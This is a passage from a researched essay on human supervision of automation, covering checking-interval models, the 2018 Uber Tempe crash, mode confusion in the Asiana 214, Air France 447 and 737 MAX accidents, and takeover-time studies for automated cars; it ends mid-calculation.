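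*T* = √(2*k* / *λc*)

If a check costs $1 (*k*) and an undetected failure costs $5,000 an hour (*c*), the supervisor should check every 12 minutes when the machine fails once every 100 hours, and every two hours when it fails once every 10,000 hours. A supervisor who checks every two hours is therefore complacent only with the less reliable machine.

This formula does not fit a car, because damage from a crash does not build up gradually. If a driver has 4.8 seconds before a collision, a check a minute later is too late. To serve as a backup, the driver has to check every few seconds, however rarely the car fails.

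Supervisors also seldom know the failure probability. Someone who has seen no failures in 1,000 uses can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 330. To be equally confident that it is below the break-even point of 1 in 8,000, they would need about 24,000 uses without a failure. Months of trouble-free use can feel conclusive long before they justify checking less. The supervisor also has to do the work of every check, while a miss may harm a patient or a pedestrian instead, so the amount of checking that suits the supervisor can be too little for everyone else.

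*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* took up the objection by calculating the best sampling strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the simple rule above, the best strategy in this model did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The modellers applied it to existing data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, as the complacency account would suggest. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when it should have become less efficient if growing trust were the cause.

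The instructions in the 1992 report are another reason for doubt. The experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to supervise the automation and catch whatever it missed. People who neglected the gauges were partly following these instructions, and nobody had told them what the consequences of missing a malfunction would be.

Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore a good reason not to infer complacency from an accident or treat it as a character flaw. The deference of people who already doubted the machine's advice also counts against calling it a character flaw. But the effect on performance remains. Skitka's students who had the aid could have caught nearly every event it failed to announce, as those without it did, and could have rejected its wrong instructions by looking at instruments they knew to be accurate. An employer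 may reasonably accept such errors for the aid's benefits, but cannot then rely on the person to catch the aid's mistakes. An investigator who calls a supervisor complacent should be able to say how often that person ought to have looked, and why.

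## The Tempe crash of 2018

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Investigators often call a supervisor complacent without knowing how closely that person was checking the machine, but in this case they had a video of where the supervisor was looking. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US and does not assign legal fault.

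The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old test operator, sat alone at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 pm the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk.

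### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg 107 metres ahead; system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
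| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path; can no longer steer round it; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
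| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or identified that she was crossing the road. A few successive positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane, but the system discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly lost the record of her movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It was also not designed to predict that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

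For more than four seconds this was a silent failure, because the system had not recognised any danger to report. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second, without alerting the operator, if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking more abruptly than the system allowed. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and the pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If the system still could not avoid the collision by then, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, but did not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

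Removing only the pause would have helped little. The system could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. If it could have braked fully 1.2 seconds before the crash, the car would have hit Herzberg at under 20 mph.

### The operator's attention

Vasquez looked down for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. According to phone and streaming records, her account was playing a television show throughout the drive.

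She told investigators she had been using the tablet operators used to log events, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said she was reading a work messaging app on one phone while the show played on another, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The operator had little recent reason to expect trouble. The NTSB counts 73 earlier automated trips on this route, though Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) counts the crash trip as the 73rd. She could respond when the car alerted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

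The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Drivers seldom look beyond their own lanes on a bend, so even an attentive one might not have seen her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under maximum braking, which left slightly under 2 seconds to start braking after the end of the bend, or 3.5 seconds after the first radar detection. This calculation slightly understates the time available, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at constant speed. On the same figures, a driver who started braking about 2.6 seconds after the bend would still have stopped in time.

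Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, disputes the conclusion. He argues in *Death By Uber 4* that many or most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, because she wore dark clothes, pushed a dark bicycle and approached from the side at an unexpected place. In a police test, an officer in the car could see a similarly dressed colleague from 194 metres away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for a pedestrian. The experiments on rare hazards also suggest that someone watching the road could have missed her.

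The evidence does not support Green's further claim that looking away had no effect on the outcome. Herzberg was in view under streetlights for several seconds, far longer than the hazards in the brief clips that Kosovicheva and colleagues used. Even braking too late to stop could have given her time to clear the lane or reduced the force of the impact. An attentive operator might still have failed to prevent the crash, but Vasquez had only about one second left when she looked up.

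### The missing safeguards

Uber relied on the operator to catch the system's mistakes, but had removed or weakened several safeguards that could have helped when the operator also failed.

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's set-up switched both off during automated driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

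Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

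In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat, followed the system on a laptop and recorded its mistakes. Uber gave the driver a tablet to do this work. Some employees told Wired they had heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber says cost was not a factor. The driver now had an extra task that required looking away from the road, and nobody else was in the car to notice if the driver stopped watching.

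Every car had a camera facing the operator, so the company could have checked on operators afterwards. Managers rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Even these few reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The company retrained nine of them and fired the other nine.

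Wired interviewed two of the operators who lost their jobs. Adam Caplinger reported himself for taking a photo at a red light on his first day alone in the car. Managers then showed him video of himself typing on the phone after the car had started moving again, which he did not remember. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the office poster warning operators not to use their phones, also took a photo while working. Both said they would not have done it with a second person in the car.

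Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that test cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He urged them to restore the second operator and run far fewer cars. The self-driving division had no safety department at the time. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

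### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and braking | Off during automated driving | On |
| System's response to an emergency | Waited one second; braked hard only if that would avoid a collision | Brakes without the pause, even if only to reduce the impact |
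| Maximum increase in braking per second | 5 m/s² | 20 m/s² |
| Past positions of reclassified objects | Discarded | Kept |
| Crossing away from a crosswalk | Not a built-in expectation | A possible goal for any pedestrian |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Occasional video reviews | A camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds, and notifies a supervisor |
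| Driving limit | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber also set up a separate safety department and expanded operator training. It simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time without help from the operator. As with Volvo's simulation, the company was testing its own product. The NTSB said the second operator and the attention monitoring only began to address the failures of oversight.

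### The dispute over blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

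Vasquez bore most of the legal consequences. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days, avoiding a possible court precedent on liability (Fortune, 2018). In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (KQED). Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* reproduces law professor Bryant Walker Smith's caution that this did not exonerate Uber.

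Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Streetsblog California's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates criticized the case for ignoring her employer and the designers of the car and the road. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

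*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. News reports blamed human error, but the operators had shut off emergency cooling pumps because of misleading instrument readings about the water level.

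Elish does not claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. The accidents had become public only after long inquiries, and the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned.

The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part. Vasquez could see the road, so she had better information than the operators at Three Mile Island, and her brakes worked. The NTSB also found fault with the technology, and much of its report criticises Uber. The criminal case fits better, because Vasquez faced charges and Uber, which had designed her job, did not.

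Green objects to the word "complacency" because he thinks it blames the operator's state of mind rather than the design of the job. He also considers it circular, since investigators infer self-satisfaction from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. Green argues that they don't need the mental state, because dozens of uneventful laps in a reliable car explain why someone stopped watching. On this account, Uber created the conditions, and the NTSB blamed Vasquez largely because she was the last person who could have acted.

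This criticism is fair if complacency means a state of mind, but weaker if it means insufficient checking, a definition the NTSB also gives. The video showed how often Vasquez looked away, and would have shown it even if nobody had crossed the road. It is harder to show that she looked away because the car was reliable. Comparing her glances on early and late trips could have helped, but the published gaze analysis covers only the final drive.

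Complacency can describe the company as well as the operator. In a separate statement, NTSB vice-chairman Bruce Landsberg applied the word to Uber, which had removed the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

Green also argues that Vasquez could expect a timely takeover request, as in a Level 3 car. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, classifies the car as Level 3. But Uber had told her to monitor the road constantly, so her duty was closer to that of a Level 2 driver, whatever level the system was meant to reach.

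A simpler reply to both critics is that Vasquez broke a rule she knew. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". The NTSB called her 26.5-second glance a clear example of "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". The show was already streaming when the car reached the public road, so fading attention during the drive cannot explain why she started it.

A deliberate act can still be predictable. Uber knew that other operators were using their phones, and automation let them look down for far longer than they could while steering by hand. The breach is a good reason to hold Vasquez partly responsible, but it does not excuse Uber for continuing to rely on a single operator whom nobody was checking, after firing nine others for breaking the same rule.

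## Losing track of what the automation is doing

When Vasquez looked up, she had only about a second left to act. Other supervisors have had several minutes and still failed to prevent a crash because they did not understand what the machine was doing or what had gone wrong, even though some of them had been watching the displays the whole time.

### Watching a decision and making one

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studied what happens when people have to take back a decision they handed over. Participants solved navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. In some conditions the system only advised them, and in the most automated one it decided by itself. The system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions without it.

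People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed, and people who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people shifted from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can read the relevant facts without working out how each one bears on the choice, which they would have to do if they were choosing the route themselves.

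In slides for NASA, the psychologist Christopher Wickens connects losing track of automation to the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they read. If he is right, making supervisors look at the screen more often will only partly solve the problem.

Keeping people involved in one part of a task may not protect them in another. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a control task with different divisions of work between person and computer. Automating the execution of decisions helped most while the automation worked, but people who had given up execution recovered worse when it failed. Automating the choice between options was associated with higher situation awareness, which is hard to reconcile with the 1995 result.

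### The degree-of-automation trade-off

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a general pattern that they tested in a 2014 meta-analysis. More automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage.

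For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 to +1, and +1 means every increase in automation went with a better or higher result.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
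| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The loss grew sharply when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since a person who still has to choose an action must think about the situation.

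The −0.90 figure rests on little data, though. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and both came from the research group of Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis. The rankings also recorded only whether one version did significantly better than another, so they show how consistent the direction of an effect was, but not its size in seconds or errors.

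Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers who want an AI decision aid to support a decision often automate the analysis by accident, which leaves the person as a passive supervisor. For example, a doctor may sign off every treatment but no longer work out which treatment is right.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

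Tasks that students can learn in a few hours may be a poor guide to expert work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and the degree of automation made no significant difference to it.

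*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) describes a more realistic test, in which eight licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. During each scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the plant losing coolant. More automation did not significantly affect how well the crews dealt with the fault, and their situation awareness scores rose.

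Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, while the automated procedure system itself did not. A working aid might be expected to help people manage a fault elsewhere.
- The awareness test asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.
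- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it tested only half of the trade-off.

The automation could not continue past the fault and the crew had to work out why, so the objection about the valve is weaker than it looks. Jamieson and Skraaning addressed the sample size objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. But more data cannot fix the awareness measure, so the reported rise in awareness is less convincing than the lack of an effect on performance.

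The trade-off therefore has reasonable support in simple tasks, but nobody has shown that it holds as strongly for expert crews. The nuclear crews also had time to think and a written procedure to follow, so their results may not apply well to a pilot close to the ground or a driver with seconds to take over.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that "degree" of automation usefully describes real equipment. Several airlines ranked their cockpit automation in fixed levels but later abandoned the rankings, because pilots can combine the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine power) and other features in ways that do not fit a single order from low to high. A pilot needs to know which combination is active and what it will do.

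### Modes and surprises

A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system responds to a given instruction. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes the system is in one mode but it is in another, so an action that would have been correct in the first mode has the wrong effect.

SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of about 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as they intended.

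In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots lose track of which mode the automation is in. Modern cockpits have many modes, and some change without a command from the crew. For example, the autopilot may switch modes when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude or approaches a speed limit. Often the only sign is a change in a short label at the top of a display.

The result is what Sarter and Woods called an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something the crew did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Pilots then ask what the automation is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. The last question matters most for recovering control, because a pilot who can predict the automation's next action has time to prevent it.

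Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Wickens's NASA slides mention a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level while the imbalance grew. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

These cases differ from the usual laboratory failure, in which the automation stops or gives a wrong answer. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation events to argue that defining failure this narrowly limits what experiments can explain. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Randall Mumaw argues for shifting attention away from failures altogether. He sees the main job of human-factors specialists as specifying how the interface conveys what the automation is doing,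 including when it "performs as designed" and an accident still follows. The two positions are compatible, since an experimenter needs realistic failures to test whether a better interface helps.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco, killing three of the 307 people on board. The aircraft had become too slow because the crew believed the autothrottle was maintaining its speed. No mechanical fault explained the crash.

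The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, with an instructor in the other front seat. The airport's electronic glide path was out of service, so they were landing by eye, and the aircraft was too high. The NTSB's report reconstructs what followed:

| What the pilot flying did | What the action was for | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the "flight level change" mode | To descend faster | Began to climb, because the altitude selected for an abandoned landing was above the aircraft |
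| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | To stop the climb | Switched the autothrottle to "hold", a mode in which it does not control speed |
| Lowered the nose | To get down to the correct path | Left the engines at idle |

The display showed the change to "hold", but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. In other modes, the 777's autothrottle would have engaged automatically and added power when the speed fell too low. It did not do this in "hold", and the pilot flying did not know about the exception. An FAA test pilot had raised concerns about the same behaviour in 2010 while testing the Boeing 787.

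At 500 feet, about 35 seconds before impact, the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots. The engines were still idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the 700 or so it needed. Under Asiana's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, by which point the aircraft could no longer do so.

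Mode confusion explains why nobody was controlling the speed, but not why nobody noticed it falling when it was displayed in front of both pilots. The NTSB attributed that to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Its finding of probable cause included the crew's poor monitoring and their late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and said Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained these systems adequately.

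*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides the influences on automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. All three contributed in this case. The pilot held a mistaken belief, the autothrottle had an obscure exception, and the airline's training was incomplete.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and sounded an alarm, but the two co-pilots had no advance warning and received no message that the speed readings had failed.

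The final report by the BEA, France's accident investigator, describes a manageable problem. The procedure was to hold a known nose angle and power setting until the readings came back, which they did within about a minute. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

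The A330's computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft when speed readings are reliable. When the readings disagreed, the computers also switched to a mode without that protection, so pulling back on the stick could now cause a stall.

The feedback then became misleading. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds but stopped as the situation got worse, because the system rejected its sensor readings once the measured speed was very low. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The guidance bars that show the pilot where to point the nose disappeared and reappeared, and sometimes indicated that it should go up.

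The captain had been resting and returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had more than 50 times as much time as the driver approaching a stopped vehicle, but they never completed the second of the five steps, understanding what was happening.

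More time helps only if the supervisor can use it to find out what is wrong. The BEA also found that the co-pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so their difficulties went beyond poor understanding.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s in certain steep manoeuvres. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and on both flights the sensor gave false readings.

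During certification, Boeing had considered an unwanted activation of MCAS. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement, counter it with switches on the control column and, if it continued, cut power to the motor causing it. Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway motor, so Boeing did not describe MCAS in their manual.

In a 2019 review, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by reproducing only the nose-down movement. The tests did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement or the other alerts the fault would set off.

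The Lion Air crew faced many of those alerts at once. The captain's control column shook from take-off to warn of a stall, and the crew saw messages that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. MCAS also behaved unlike a typical runaway motor, because it pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds, stopped when the pilot corrected it, and began again five seconds after the correction ended. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

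Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. There had been earlier evidence of this. A US congressional inquiry reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, compared with the usual assumption of four seconds, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

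The Ethiopian crew had more information, because Boeing had issued a bulletin after the first crash. They cut power to the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the backup wheel by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew had largely understood the problem and still failed to stabilise the aircraft, so a design that depends on a quick diagnosis can fail even when the crew makes one.

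Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilot. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) traces the accidents involving the original version to a design built up from layers of separate rules, and notes that the revision adds more conditions. The changes remove the most dangerous behaviour, but they give pilots more logic to understand if something unexpected happens.

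### What accident investigations can establish

Flight recorders show which mode the automation was in, what the pilots did with the controls and when each alarm sounded, but not what the pilots believed. The Asiana pilots survived and could describe what they had expected the autothrottle to do. For Air France 447, the BEA had to infer the crew's understanding from their words and control movements, so its account of why the pilot kept pulling the nose up is less certain than its account of the stall.

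Crash reports also leave out the flights on which a crew was confused and recovered. Gawron's review lists 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, but such a list cannot show how often mode confusion occurs or what share of cases end badly. It also cannot settle the dispute over the degree of automation, because that would require comparing these flights with similar ones in less automated aircraft. The three cases here do show that professional crews can lose track of automation in real work, whatever the average effect in a simulator.

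Investigators can partly fill the gap by looking for flights that had the same problem and landed safely. The BEA examined 13 earlier losses of airspeed readings on similar Airbus aircraft and found that every crew had kept control. The Lion Air aircraft had the same MCAS fault on its previous flight, but that crew, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, cut power to the motor and reached their destination. These comparisons show that the failures were survivable, but not that an average crew would have survived them, and a safety assessment has to hold for nearly every crew.

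Investigators who agree on the sequence of events can still disagree about its cause. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the crash of flight 302 to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report had neglected the crew's performance, because the crew could have recovered if they had controlled their speed better and used the existing procedures earlier. Both claims can be true, but Boeing had relied on the crew's response when it judged MCAS safe, so a trained crew's mistakes amid the cockpit alerts are also evidence against Boeing's safety assessment.

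## How long drivers need to take over

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots responding to a fault within seconds. Level 3 cars similarly rely on a quick response from drivers, who may be watching a film when the takeover request comes. Researchers have tested this mostly in driving simulators, where people do something distracting while the car drives itself, then have to take control.

### When the clock stops

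*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulator study in which 32 BMW employees travelled at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The drivers worked on a visual task on a screen and had been told that the system was flawless and needed no watching. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside, revealing an accident blocking the lane. At the same moment, the car issued a takeover request with a tone and a dashboard icon. Half the drivers had a time budget of 5 seconds, and the other half had 7.

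A driver's response has several stages, and any of them could count as taking over:

| Stage | Average time, 5-second budget | Average time, 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |

The braking and steering times come from the 2013 experiment, and the other two rows come from a 2014 paper by Gold and Klaus Bengler that used the same time budgets. With a 7-second budget, the reported takeover time would be half as long if a study measured until drivers put their hands on the wheel instead of until they steered.

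An international standard defines takeover time as the time from the request to "the start of manual driving". Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, note that some researchers take this to mean physical readiness, such as touching the wheel, while others take it to mean the first deliberate input. They prefer the second meaning, partly because physical readiness takes about the same time in different situations. The second meaning is also better for safety, because resting a hand on the wheel does not help avoid a crash.

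To measure takeover time, researchers have to decide which driver actions count as deliberate. Gold and colleagues counted turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10% of the way, to exclude accidental movements and small corrections. Other teams use different thresholds. Some experiments also let drivers see the obstacle before the request, so it is unclear whether they responded to the obstacle or the request. Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, and leaving them out makes drivers look faster on average.

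### What makes drivers faster or slower

The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time until drivers deliberately intervened, although in some studies this meant pressing a button. The studies supplied 520 average times, each for one group of drivers in one condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than this, because each average combines faster and slower drivers.

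Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Hand-held device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

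The last comparison rests on five or fewer studies. How much hand-held devices delay drivers is also uncertain. The estimate was about 0.6 seconds in a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between the studies. But the team found with all three of its methods that holding a device slows drivers down, probably because they need time to move their arms back to the wheel.

Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. The average was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast people can respond from how fast they are motivated to respond. Someone with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first. The 2.72-second mean therefore depends partly on how much time the experimenters allowed and is not a fixed human reaction time.

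The takeover times in these studies may be shorter than in real driving. Most of the studies tested the same people in more than one condition, so many participants had practised, while a driver on the road might go months without a request. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and simulators could bias the results the other way, since people who face no real danger have less reason to hurry.

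More recent work has not replaced these figures. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles in June 2026 and still relied on the 2.72-second mean. They also cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. Such records usually come from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road, so they are weak evidence of how quickly someone reading a newspaper would take over. Liang and colleagues warn that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

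### Designing for the slowest drivers

Some takeovers are not urgent. For example, a car may hand back control because its motorway exit is approaching. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control with no time pressure, either while reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. Takeover times were longer and varied more when drivers were reading. According to EE World's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), takeover times in the study ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

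Some drivers may have been in no hurry, so the longest times do not show that anyone needs 25 seconds. But the car has to cope with slow responses whatever their cause. That is why the researchers argued in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers should consider the range of times as well as the average.

Takeover times are usually skewed to the right, meaning that most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. A rough calculation shows how much those few matter. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 1.12 times the median. If takeover times follow a log-normal curve, a common model for skewed data in which the logarithms of the times form a normal curve, then that ratio also fixes the spread:

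spread of the logarithms: σ = √(2 × ln 1.123) ≈ 0.48

share still not in control after *t* seconds = 1 − Φ(ln(*t* / median) / σ)

Here Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. The table shows the formula's results for the overall mean of 2.72 seconds and for the mean of 3.61 seconds in groups that held a device.

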